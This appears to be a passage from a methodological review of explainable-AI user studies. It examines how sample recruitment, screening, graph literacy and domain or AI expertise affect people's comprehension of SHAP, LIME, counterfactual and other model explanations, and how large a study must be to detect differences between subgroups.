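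This is good evidence for Druckman and Kam's position, though it comes from online workers rather than students. But the agreement between samples depends on the treatment. When Krupnikov and Levine tested treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others, the results from different samples agreed less well.

### Opinions and skills

Experiments on opinions may not be a good guide to experiments on explanations. The experiments that Coppock and colleagues analysed mostly measured how some material affected social and political attitudes. In a typical experiment, a participant reads a short text about trade or immigration and then gives an opinion. Almost every adult who answers online surveys can read the text, and the opinion question has no correct answer.

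A test of an explanation usually has a correct answer, and finding it can require a particular skill. Graph literacy, for example, is an obvious reason why replacing text with a plot might affect people differently. The effect of an argument about trade policy may not depend on any such skill.

Coppock and colleagues did not compare groups by graph literacy. The closest characteristic they compared was education, which is fairly strongly correlated with graph literacy in the United States. The similar effects they found across education levels don't show that graph literacy wouldn't matter, because the treatments didn't require reading a graph, so skill at reading graphs couldn't have changed their effects.

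Test scores also have upper and lower limits, so the same change can raise them more in one group than in another. Suppose a clearer legend doubles everyone's odds of answering a question correctly. Someone's chance of a correct answer would rise by 17 points if it started at 50%, to 67%, but by 5 points if it started at 90%, to 95%. A study of people who already had a 90% chance would make the legend look hardly worth adding.

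Coppock and McClellan (2019) also compared an online sample with national benchmarks, by repeating well-known experiments on Lucid, a marketplace for survey participants. The results were close except for treatments intended to dispel the rumour that the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, would set up "death panels". These treatments resemble explanations more than most persuasive messages do, since they try to correct a false belief about how something works. One exception proves little, and beliefs about this law had a lot to do with politics, but researchers who study explanations should not assume that their online results will match national ones.

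The replications therefore support using online workers to compare explanations that take similarly little skill to read, such as two wordings of the sentence "the model would have approved the loan if you had owed 4,000 less". They give much less support for comparing two formats when one needs a skill that the other doesn't. They give no support for assuming that the public would score the same as online workers, because they compared effects across groups rather than the groups' actual scores.

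### How recruitment and screening narrow a sample

The people in an online study have passed through several filters, most of which favour those who are good at this kind of task. They had internet access, joined a platform, noticed the study, thought it paid enough and finished it. Researchers often add their own conditions. For a study of people without technical expertise, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, accepted only Prolific workers with a university degree, at least ten previous submissions and a 100% approval rate, meaning that no researcher had ever rejected their work.

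Requiring a minimum approval rate is an easy way to avoid people who click at random, and experienced workers are less likely to misunderstand the instructions. But people who often misread tasks will have more submissions rejected, so requiring a perfect record also selects for people who understand what researchers ask of them. A study that recruits only such people would make most explanations look easier to understand than they are.

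Dropout can also narrow a sample. Brockbank and colleagues lost 51 of their 450 Prolific participants (11%) but only 12 of their 726 students (2%). Some had technical problems, but people who find charts difficult may also be more likely to give up on 66 questions about them. If so, the average score of those who remained is too high, and more so for the Prolific group.

A graph quiz at the start of a study has the strongest effect because it selects people directly for graph literacy. Kruschel and colleagues' quiz removed 26 of 83 people, and Abdul and colleagues' much harder one removed nearly four in five. Narayanan and colleagues excluded people who failed practice questions. The 400 online workers who took Garcia-Retamero and colleagues' 13-question scale averaged one question more than the American public, about a third of a standard deviation. A rough calculation of how such quizzes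 affect the claim can assume that people who start an online study have this advantage, that skill follows a bell curve and that the quiz measures it perfectly.

Kruschel and colleagues' participants would then correspond to roughly the best 55% of the public at reading graphs, and Abdul and colleagues' to roughly the best 13%. These figures rest on assumptions, the most doubtful being that the quiz is perfect. Many of the people who failed the harder quiz may have been careless rather than unskilled, in which case those who passed were less exceptional than these figures suggest. Even so, the percentage who pass is not the percentage of the public that a result covers, because the volunteers were already better than average before the quiz removed anyone.

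Carelessness and lack of skill need different tests. An instruction such as "choose the third answer" screens out people who aren't reading the questions, but people who can't read a line graph can still follow it. A graph quiz screens out both groups without distinguishing between them. When researchers report only that they "excluded low-quality responses", readers can't tell whether the study excluded careless participants or weak graph readers.

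### One experiment with two samples

Chromik and colleagues ran their experiment on two groups, so it shows what a researcher can learn from a second sample. They tested whether people overestimate how well they understand a model after seeing explanations of single predictions. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In earlier experiments on everyday devices, people who were sure they knew how something worked thought they knew less once they had to explain it.

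Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and used seven features. Cells were red where SHAP showed that a feature raised the estimated risk and blue where it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could sort the rows, load different requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

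They then wrote how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about it. For six, they predicted the risk for a new request by choosing one of five ranges. For the other two, they picked the riskiest or the safest of three requests. Finally, they saw how many answers they had got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

Forty people from a university mailing list did this on a video call with a moderator. Another 107 people from Prolific did it alone, after spending some time looking at the predictions without explanations.

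| Average self-rating | University group | Prolific group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The main result appeared in both groups: by the end, 63% of the university group and 72% of the Prolific group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the university group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the Prolific group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. The difference between the groups' scores is small enough to be chance, though the university group's wrong answers were significantly closer to the right ones.

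The groups differed in when they lost confidence. Writing down an explanation lowered the university group's ratings but made no significant difference to the Prolific group's, which hardly changed until participants saw their results. A designer who had tested only the university group might wrongly conclude that asking people to explain the model in their own words corrects overconfidence in general.

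The experiment can't show whether students and online workers respond differently to writing, because the groups also differed in whether a moderator was watching, how much they earned and whether they first saw the predictions alone. The university group spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes in the Prolific group. Chromik and colleagues believe the moderator's presence made people think harder, which is plausible. Testing this would also require students working alone and online workers with a moderator. Using two samples with two procedures is a useful check on results that appear in both, but it can't explain why a result appears in only one.

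Both groups in this comparison were educated. Half of the university group had only a high-school diploma so far, while the Prolific group had to have degrees, so the online workers were older and more qualified than the students. Chromik and colleagues describe their participants as educated lay users and warn that the illusion may be stronger or weaker in other audiences. But they conclude that "users overestimate the understanding they gain", which would count as an unrestricted claim under Peters and Carman's rule.

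The general claim may well be true of people without degrees, because psychologists have found the same illusion with bicycles, tides and government policies, and the illusion doesn't depend on knowing how to read SHAP values. There is no comparable reason to expect the public's confidence to drop by the same amount or at the same stage. The stage already differed between two groups of educated people.

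## Do weaker graph readers understand explanations less well?

Students, online workers and the public differ in graph literacy, but this affects how two explanations rank only if the advantage of one over the other depends on graph literacy. Several studies of explanations have looked for effects of people's skills and backgrounds, and most found little. Research on medical risks, however, has found that strong graph readers learn more from graphs and weak ones learn more from numbers. The studies of explanations can't rule out the same pattern, because most did not measure graph literacy and none compared a plot with text separately for weak and strong graph readers.

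### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), compared three ways of drawing SHAP values. The researchers trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. They showed people its prediction for a house, along with a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. Only the waterfall and force plots show how the features' contributions add up to the prediction, so the researchers expected them to work better, especially for people with more skill.

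Everyone came from Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three displays, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three were about combining contributions. The first experiment had 267 participants. Its published regression implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

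| Display | Importance | Direction | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Participants did about equally well with the bar chart and the waterfall plot, even on questions about combining contributions, which the waterfall plot should make easier. The waterfall plot had a small advantage on the harder questions among people who saw it second.

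People did worse with the force plot than with the other displays, but mainly when they saw it first. Those who had already answered questions about another display did about as well with it. A follow-up with 279 new participants tested a waterfall plot that people read from top to bottom and a force plot with positive contributions on the right. The new designs did not clearly help, although the force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots. That is reasonable because no evidence favours them, but the evidence that they are worse is modest. The force plot was also the only horizontal display, so its layout may have been the problem.

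The researchers then tested whether people's skills changed these results, using three sets of self-ratings:

- visual familiarity, with four statements such as "I have graphed a lot of data in the past"
- "cognitive skills", with six statements about enjoying difficult thinking
- knowledge of AI, with three questions whose answers run from no knowledge to expertise.

Each item has five possible answers. The article does not report how participants' scores were spread, so readers can't tell how many people rated themselves as inexperienced with graphs.

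Visual familiarity had no significant effect on people's scores or on the differences in scores between displays. Across all 546 participants, people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower. People who enjoyed difficult thinking did somewhat better at combining contributions with the bar chart, but not with the waterfall plot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought the more complex displays would suit such people.

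Collaris and colleagues conclude that their recommendations apply to all users regardless of visual literacy. This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test anyone's visual literacy. Participants instead rated themselves on four statements, mostly about making and analysing graphs, and someone who never makes graphs may still read them well. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues compared self-ratings with a test and showed that self-ratings are a poor substitute.

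### Reading too much into an explanation

One of the nine questions was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value shows what the feature's current value contributes, not what another value would contribute. But 91% of participants wrongly thought the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime must make a house cheaper.

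Yueqing Xuan and colleagues focused on this kind of mistake in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a model that uses measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a disease. For 101 people the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and for 99 it was a decision tree.

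Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. Another was a decision surface, a map of how the prediction for one patient changes with two of the features. The other two were a counterfactual statement in words and the model itself, shown either as a tree or as an equation with a table of its weights.

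For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement could be settled from what the explanation showed, which Xuan and colleagues call explicated information. The other concerned unspecified information, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart of importance can show that glucose matters most to the model, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A decision surface for glucose and BMI shows how the prediction changes with those two features, but not whether they matter more than the other five.

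| Explanation | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the published regression. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance at recognizing missing information with three of the explanations. They drew conclusions that the explanation did not support, most often with the two displays they otherwise understood best. With feature importance and the model itself, people who made this mistake were also more confident than those who avoided it.

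Xuan and colleagues gave participants the four-question Short Graph Literacy scale after showing them the explanations. The average score was 2.46, compared with 2.2 in the American sample used to validate the scale. Scores ranged from 0 to 4, and about a fifth of participants had no education beyond high school, so the sample included some weak graph readers.

People with higher graph literacy did slightly worse on explicated information (correlation −0.20). Graph literacy was not significantly related to scores on unspecified information or to total scores. More educated people did better on both kinds of information.

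The negative correlation is hard to explain. If strong graph readers had chosen "cannot infer" too often out of caution, they should have done better on unspecified information. The correlation may be due to chance, since the researchers examined many personal characteristics. Even if it is real, graph literacy would account for only about 4% of the variation in scores, and with 200 people the correlation could plausibly lie between −0.33 and −0.06.

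The analysis also combined all four explanations into one score, although the counterfactual was a sentence and the logistic regression was an equation with a table. If graph literacy helped people with the bar chart and the decision surface but not with the text, a combined score would partly hide that difference. Testing whether graph literacy is a moderator would require comparing how it relates to comprehension for each of the four explanations. Xuan and colleagues have published the data needed to do this, though they include only one statement of each kind per explanation, which is limited evidence.

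### Experience, age and personality

Other researchers have looked for differences related to people's backgrounds and personalities. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 Prolific workers to check comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most in each comment, and a bar chart showed their weights. After 20 minutes, participants answered 12 questions about the system, worth 15 points in total.

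Nimmo and colleagues found that only age and one personality trait, openness to new ideas, predicted understanding. More open people scored lower, as did older people, with a person ten years older scoring about 0.6 points lower on average. Gender and experience with AI made no significant difference. They suggest that lay users may be more alike than different, and question whether designers should tailor explanations to fine-grained characteristics.

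The result for experience is weak evidence, because most participants reported little. On a scale from 0 to 10, 95% of the answers were between 1 and 4, and none was above 6. Nimmo and colleagues did not measure graph literacy, and their questions covered how to use the interface as well as how the model worked.

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, aimed to check these findings with better measures. They used a 44-question personality inventory and an objective test of machine-learning knowledge. They also happened to have 149 participants, who predicted whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged eight cases alone, then again with a model's prediction and a SHAP waterfall plot. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the model was right about only half of them.

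When Khadar and colleagues analysed demographics, experience and personality separately with standard linear methods, they found no clear effects. They then analysed the participants with generalized additive models, which can detect curved relationships, and found three significant results. In one, people who knew more about machine learning were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong or ignore it when it was right.

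These results need confirmation, because testing 12 characteristics against five outcomes gives 60 possible relationships, and about three should be significant at the 5% level by chance. Two of the three significant relationships did pass the 1% level, where chance would produce fewer than one. But the outcomes were trust, confidence and reliance, so the study shows little about comprehension. It also excluded people who got fewer than half of the questions on the machine-learning test right, which removed those with the least knowledge.

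An earlier study, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020), comes closest to finding an effect of skill. Participants tried software that builds machine-learning models automatically and rated how well they could make sense of its output. People who did well on tests of numeracy and of cognitive reflection (the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it) gave higher ratings.

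Only 38 people were in this analysis, and at least 25 of them had degrees. The researchers also used a procedure that adds and removes predictors to find the best-fitting combination, which tends to make the remaining predictors look stronger than they are. The ratings measured people's sense of understanding rather than their actual comprehension. The result makes numeracy worth testing, but it can't show that weak graph readers understand explanations less well.

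### Numbers or pictures?

*Numbers Can Be Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Gaissmaier, Wegwarth and colleagues, 2012) compared graphics with numbers for presenting health information. The researchers randomly gave 275 people in Germany one of 14 printouts about either painkillers or the risks of smoking. Some printouts contained only numbers, such as "4 out of 10" patients benefiting from a drug. Others showed the same information with graphics that ranged from plain bars to photographs of people or pills. All participants also took the 13-question Graph Literacy Scale.

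Some questions required only the general picture, such as which drug had the fewest side effects. Others required exact figures, such as how many patients would have side effects with ibuprofen. The researchers asked the questions while people could see the printout and tested their memory later, including after two weeks.

People with high graph literacy understood and remembered more from graphics than from numbers, while people with low graph literacy did better with numbers, as in the invented example of the shape plot and the text. The realism of the graphics made no difference. Both groups found the graphics more attractive, so asking people which format they like would not identify those who do better with numbers.

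The reversal was only just significant (p = .04), so relying on this experiment alone would be risky. But other studies are consistent with it. Gaissmaier and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, in which adding graphs to numbers helped only people with high graph literacy. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Graph Literacy*, found that icon arrays improved understanding of risks more often among people with high graph literacy. *How People with Low and High Graph Literacy Process Health Graphs* (2015), an eye-tracking study, cites four earlier publications for the claim that the benefit of graphs depends on who reads them.

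In *When higher bars are not larger quantities* (2012), weak graph readers were also more likely to trust the height of a bar even when the axis labels or scale gave it a different meaning. They could easily make the same mistake with explanations, for example when a lender's model predicts the risk of default and a long bar to the right counts against the applicant.

The results of a larger, more recent experiment are less clear. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, Tiede and Gaissmaier gave 665 people information about six invented drugs for multiple sclerosis, presented as numbers, icon arrays or a mixture of both. Time pressure reduced knowledge more with icon arrays than with numbers, which suggests that icon arrays take more effort to read. Graph literacy was related to some measures of understanding but did not protect people from the effects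 of time pressure.

This result doesn't settle whether weak graph readers do better with numbers, because that question was not among the study's listed hypotheses and research questions. The study also used the four-question graph test, and participants' answers to it were especially inconsistent in this sample.

The medical findings are compatible with Collaris and colleagues' results. The medical studies compared a format that required reading a graph with one that didn't, whereas Collaris and colleagues compared three graphs. If weak graph readers find all three equally hard, the ranking won't change. The difficulty should still lower their overall scores, but people with less visual familiarity did not score lower. Either the self-ratings were too crude to identify weak graph readers or these plots were easy enough for them.

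### How many people would it take?

A study that is large enough to compare two explanations may be far too small to test whether graph literacy changes the comparison. Suppose N people take part, half see a plot and half see a text, and scores have a standard deviation of σ in each group. The plot's advantage is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, which is the typical error due to chance, is

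√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose half the people in each group are weak graph readers and half are strong. There are four averages, each from N/4 people. The plot's advantage among strong readers minus its advantage among weak readers has a standard error of

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the difference between subgroups is twice that of the overall effect. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a study needs four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect. If the difference is also only half as large as the overall effect, the error must be halved again, which brings the total to 16 times as many people.

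In an invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the plot's overall advantage is 10 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Setting 10 = 2.8 × 2 × 25/√N gives N = 196 people. If the advantage is 15 points for strong readers and 5 for weak ones, the difference between the two advantages is also 10 points, but detecting it takes 784 people. If the advantages are 12.5 and 7.5 points, detecting the 5-point difference takes 3,136.

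Very large differences can be detected with far fewer people. In the invented example, the plot was 15 points better for strong readers and 20 points worse for weak ones, and 64 people would be enough to detect that 35-point difference. But this assumes that half of them are weak readers. If p is the share of strong readers, the required number is multiplied by 1/(4p(1 − p)). With 90% strong readers, as in the student sample, it rises from 64 to about 178.

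Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 288 people to detect a medium-sized difference between displays. They did not plan for differences between subgroups. Showing each person two displays reduced the number of people needed for both kinds of comparison, but comparing two equal subgroups still takes four times as many people as comparing displays.

About a third of the 546 participants, or 182, should have seen both a bar chart and a waterfall plot. If someone has an even chance of getting each of nine questions right, chance alone gives the gap between their two scores a standard deviation of about 24 points. The difference in the average gap between people with high and low visual familiarity would then have a standard error of 2 × 24/√182 = 3.5 points. By this rough calculation, their combined data could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, or somewhat less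 if the analysis also included people who saw only one display.

That would easily reveal a 35-point difference between strong and weak readers if the self-ratings sorted people correctly. But suppose self-ratings correlate at 0.35 with tested graph literacy, as they did among Garcia-Retamero and colleagues' online workers, and both follow a bell curve. Only about 61% of people in the upper half on self-ratings would then be in the upper half on the test. The other 39% would be in the wrong group, and the same would be true of the lower half. The 35-point difference would shrink to 35 × (0.61 − 0.39), or about 8 points, which the study could miss. With the correlation of 0.58 that the same researchers found among Spanish students, the difference would be about 14 points, which the study would probably find.

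### Other reasons for finding no effect

A study can also miss the effect of a skill because its participants vary too little in it. If scores are normally distributed and graph literacy has a correlation of 0.5 with comprehension in the public, the correlation falls to about 0.33 when the study uses a quiz to exclude the bottom half of graph readers.

Requiring a degree has a weaker effect than such a quiz. Suppose 40% of people have degrees and education correlates with graph literacy at 0.54, the US correlation. About 28% of graduates would then rank in the bottom half of the public for graph literacy. With the German correlation of 0.29, the share would be about 39%. So Collaris and colleagues' sample probably had too few weak readers, but is unlikely to have had none. The lack of an actual test is the bigger weakness.

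Skill can also make little difference on very easy or very hard questions, and Collaris and colleagues' study had both. People were right about importance nearly 90% of the time with the bar chart, but at most 9% were right about what would happen if a feature increased. The questions about combining contributions were in between, so strong graph readers could have done clearly better on them. These extremes therefore can't fully explain the null result.

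### Simple plots may need little skill

The null results may also be correct for simple plots. Finding the longest bar is one of the easiest graph-reading tasks, and SHAP's waterfall plot prints the size of each contribution, so people don't have to judge lengths. A reader who can compare numbers could answer many of the questions with very little graph literacy.

Xuan and colleagues' results for the decision surface offer some support for this view, because 85% of a fairly mixed group judged the explicated statement correctly. Suppose a quarter of these people were weak graph readers. Even if everyone else was right, at least 40% of the weak readers must have been right too, since (0.85 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.40. If 90% of the others were right, then 70% of the weak readers were. They may have done worse than average, but most of them could probably read the map.

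The hardest questions in both studies required knowing what an explanation leaves out, which a general graph test does not measure. Someone may read every bar correctly and still believe that an important feature must raise the prediction, or that a negative contribution will grow if the feature increases. If these are the main mistakes, strong graph readers will make them almost as often as weak ones, and graph literacy will predict little about how well people understand explanations, even in a large study with a good test.

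This argument doesn't extend to shape plots. Reading a jagged curve in log-odds takes more skill than finding the longest bar, and the studies of curves by Kruschel and colleagues and by Abdul and colleagues used graph quizzes that removed the people most likely to struggle with it.

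## Does understanding carry over between experts, lay people and cultures?

A declined loan applicant, a loan officer and the engineer who built the lender's model may understand the same waterfall plot differently even if they read graphs equally well, because they know different things about lending and models. Applicants who grew up in different countries may also expect different things from an explanation. Researchers have compared experts with lay people several times, but rarely by testing comprehension, and most of what they know about either group comes from Western participants.

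### Three kinds of expertise

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as which borrowers tend to repay. Analysis expertise is knowledge of data analysis and statistics. AI expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work. A loan officer may have only domain expertise, while an engineer may have only the other two. Graph literacy is closest to analysis expertise, while knowing that a GAM adds up its curves is a small part of AI expertise.

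Each kind of expertise could affect a study differently. A loan officer may see from the application alone that a refusal is wrong, so she could score well on a test of spotting the model's errors without understanding the explanation. An engineer may understand exactly how the model reached its prediction but not recognize that the prediction is absurd.

According to Ziadeh and Knoche, domain experts rely less on explanations of single decisions because they can judge the case from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. People who know data analysis want control over each step, and people who know AI ask how the model performed in training and testing. These findings are mostly about what people want from a system, which may differ between groups even when comprehension doesn't.

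People with one kind of expertise also tend to have others. For example, Ziadeh and Knoche class a 2020 study of data scientists by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues as involving expertise in both analysis and AI. If data scientists understood a shape plot better than loan applicants did, the comparison could not show whether they were better at reading curves or knew more about models. A designer would need to know which, since a short note about adding up the curves might help people who know little about models but would do little for people who have trouble reading curves.

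### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Testing the same people on a subject they know and one they don't is one way to isolate the effect of domain knowledge. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) did this with handwritten digits, using 96 native English speakers recruited through Prolific in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Everyone saw digits in the familiar 0–9 notation and in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka, and half started with each.

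A neural network had classified every digit. As an explanation, participants saw the three training images that had most influenced the classification. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct and how helpful the explanation was. Before each set, they saw a standard version of every digit with its label, so they could do even the Kannada task without knowing the script. Each set had 12 correct classifications and 9 errors.

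| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that people recognized | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognized | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on a correct classification | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on an error | 15.4 | 15.4 |

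The percentages seem to leave out ratings at the middle of the scale. Participants gave 1,152 ratings of correct classifications in each set (96 participants × 12), but the percentages use only 1,144 of them for the familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If the same is true of the errors, performance on them was even worse than it looks, because people who took a side on a Kannada error accepted it 57% of the time. Participants also spent no longer on Kannada errors than on errors on familiar digits, and they rated the explanations as at least moderately helpful. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two sets, so measuring only these would not have revealed the problem.

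Performance clearly differed between the two sets, and the size of the gap depended on whether the model was right. In the experiment, 43% of the classifications were errors, and the figures imply an overall gap of about 20 points. The network's actual error rate was about 4%. If people had seen errors only that often, and had judged correct and incorrect classifications as well as they did in the experiment, the gap would have been about 11 points.

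Because the same people saw both sets, differences in graph literacy, education or knowledge of AI can't explain the result. But the Kannada digits may be harder to tell apart. Ford and Keane matched the images on a measure of visual similarity, which makes this less likely, though the measure may not capture what makes handwriting ambiguous to people. Testing Kannada readers who don't know the other digits would show whether familiarity is the reason. If it is, their results should be the reverse.

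Ford and Keane also conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar set. Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone saw explanations, so we don't know how many of the Kannada errors people would have recognized without them. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues did include a group without explanations, but only with familiar digits. There, the examples made people judge the model's errors as less wrong, though people still recognized them as errors. Ford and Keane also didn't compare two kinds of explanation, so their results don't show whether the best explanation for people who know a subject is also the best for people who don't.

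### Mushroom experts and students

Real experts differ from lay people in how they use an explanation as well as in how accurately they read it. For *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024), researchers in Kraków interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. Thirteen were mushroom experts, including professional mycologists and experienced amateurs. The others were university students, some with a technical background and some from the social sciences and humanities. All participants thought aloud as they went through slides with statistics about the data and several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and anchors (if-then rules).

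All the experts objected that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. The model instead used features of parts such as the cap and stalk. Some experts stopped interpreting the slides and talked about mushroom biology. Bobek and colleagues think some of these experts could not read the plot and fell back on what they knew, while others saw no value in it for identifying a species. Experts used the explanations mainly to judge the data behind the model, and gave up on a plot when it conflicted with their knowledge.

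The students had the opposite problem. They tried to decipher the charts but mostly didn't relate them to real mushrooms or ask whether the data made sense. A few did question whether it would be safe to pick mushrooms this way. Others trusted the model enough to be willing to set aside what they knew about mushrooms.

Neither group properly understood how the model reached its predictions. Yet the experts and the technical students described the explanations as rather understandable, while the other students described them as rather incomprehensible. From these ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the experts understood the model, but the interviews suggest that they had mostly bypassed it.

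The students' preferences are a poor guide too. When Bobek and colleagues let them rearrange the slides and discard unhelpful ones, nobody discarded the anchors, and most students kept them at the end as a good summary. In Kaufman and colleagues' loan experiment, anchors had the lowest comprehension score of six displays. The tasks differed, but people can apparently find a display clear and be unable to answer questions about the model.

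Bobek and colleagues also report that skill at reading infographics did not notably affect how people interpreted the explanations. But the recruitment survey relied on people's assessments of their own skills, and there was no scored test of comprehension to compare them with, so the result doesn't establish that graph literacy is unimportant. The interviews are better evidence of the ways people can fail to understand an explanation than of how often they do. The groups also took part under different conditions. The students met the researchers at their university, where teachers interviewed them, while the experts joined by video call.

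The experts' behaviour suggests that a lender who tests an explanation on loan officers can't assume the result holds for applicants. A loan officer who sees that the model ignores something important may dismiss the plot, while an applicant may take the same plot as a complete account of why people get loans. We can't tell from the study which explanation either would understand best, because it did not score them.

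### Experience with AI

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Who in XAI* that people who know about AI can also be overconfident when they read explanations, though in their own way. Participants with and without a background in AI watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed numbers.

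The numbers were Q-values, the software's learned estimates of how good each action is in a given situation. The robot takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers accurately show which action it chooses, but they don't explain why one action is better than another. A viewer who sees 0.8 for moving left and 0.3 for waiting learns that moving left has the higher estimate, which the robot's movement already shows.

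Both groups had too much faith in the numbers, and the group with an AI background had more. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, gives a different reason for each group. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand the numbers.

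Ehsan and colleagues asked people to rank the robots and measured perceptions, such as how intelligent, friendly and understandable each robot seemed. They did not test whether participants could predict a robot's next move. The study therefore shows that an AI background changes how people perceive explanations and their reasons for those perceptions, but not that it changes how well they understand the explanations. It also gives a reason not to assume that an explanation that misleads AI experts must mislead everyone else more, because the experts' training was part of what misled them.

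*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten novices with ten machine-learning experts, using displays closer to the lender's. Participants used software for building models without programming. They generated and analysed a partial dependence plot, a ranking of features by importance and a SHAP explanation of one prediction, and then compared all three. Success rates ranged from 80% for SHAP to 100% for the ranking.

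The success rates combine novices and experts, so they don't show whether novices can handle these explanations nearly as well as experts. An 80% success rate on the SHAP task means that four of the 20 participants failed. If all four were novices, 60% of novices and 100% of experts succeeded, and these rates are reversed if all four were experts. The combined figure is therefore compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of 40 points in either direction. Success also included operating the software, so it doesn't measure comprehension alone.

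Abarca and colleagues compared the groups' ratings and found that novices were more satisfied with the explanations and experts were more critical of missing detail, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.082). With ten people in each group, a comparison of averages has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is very large, about 1.25 standard deviations. The study suggests that novices and experts want different amounts of detail, but it provides little evidence about whether they understand a plot equally well.

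The larger experiments by Collaris and colleagues and by Nimmo and colleagues did test comprehension, and found no clear benefit from knowing about AI. Nimmo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which gender and educational background affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted them. Preferences may differ between groups more often than comprehension does, but researchers have also looked for differences in preference more often.

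### Can expertise explain conflicting results?

Ziadeh and Knoche's main purpose was to explain why studies of AI assistance contradict each other. One of their examples is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when the recommendation is wrong. Some studies found it and others didn't. When Ziadeh and Knoche looked at who had taken part and what they had to do, they saw a pattern:

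| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on a task in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on a task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on a task like their work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The survey's text reports nine studies with automation bias, but its groups add up to ten. It also gives the number of papers it covers as 37 in one place and 41 in another. These inconsistencies don't change the pattern, which is striking for so few studies.

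Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers follow the AI because they have no reason to check it. A worker who earns a fixed amount for judging whether a stranger will commit another crime can finish sooner by accepting the recommendation. A doctor using a system meant for her own patients has a reason to check more carefully, and also knows more about the subject. The table can't separate the effects of incentive and knowledge, because the people who knew the most usually also had the most at stake. The two studies of experts doing unfamiliar kinds of task suggest that expertise alone isn't enough, but two studies are weak evidence.

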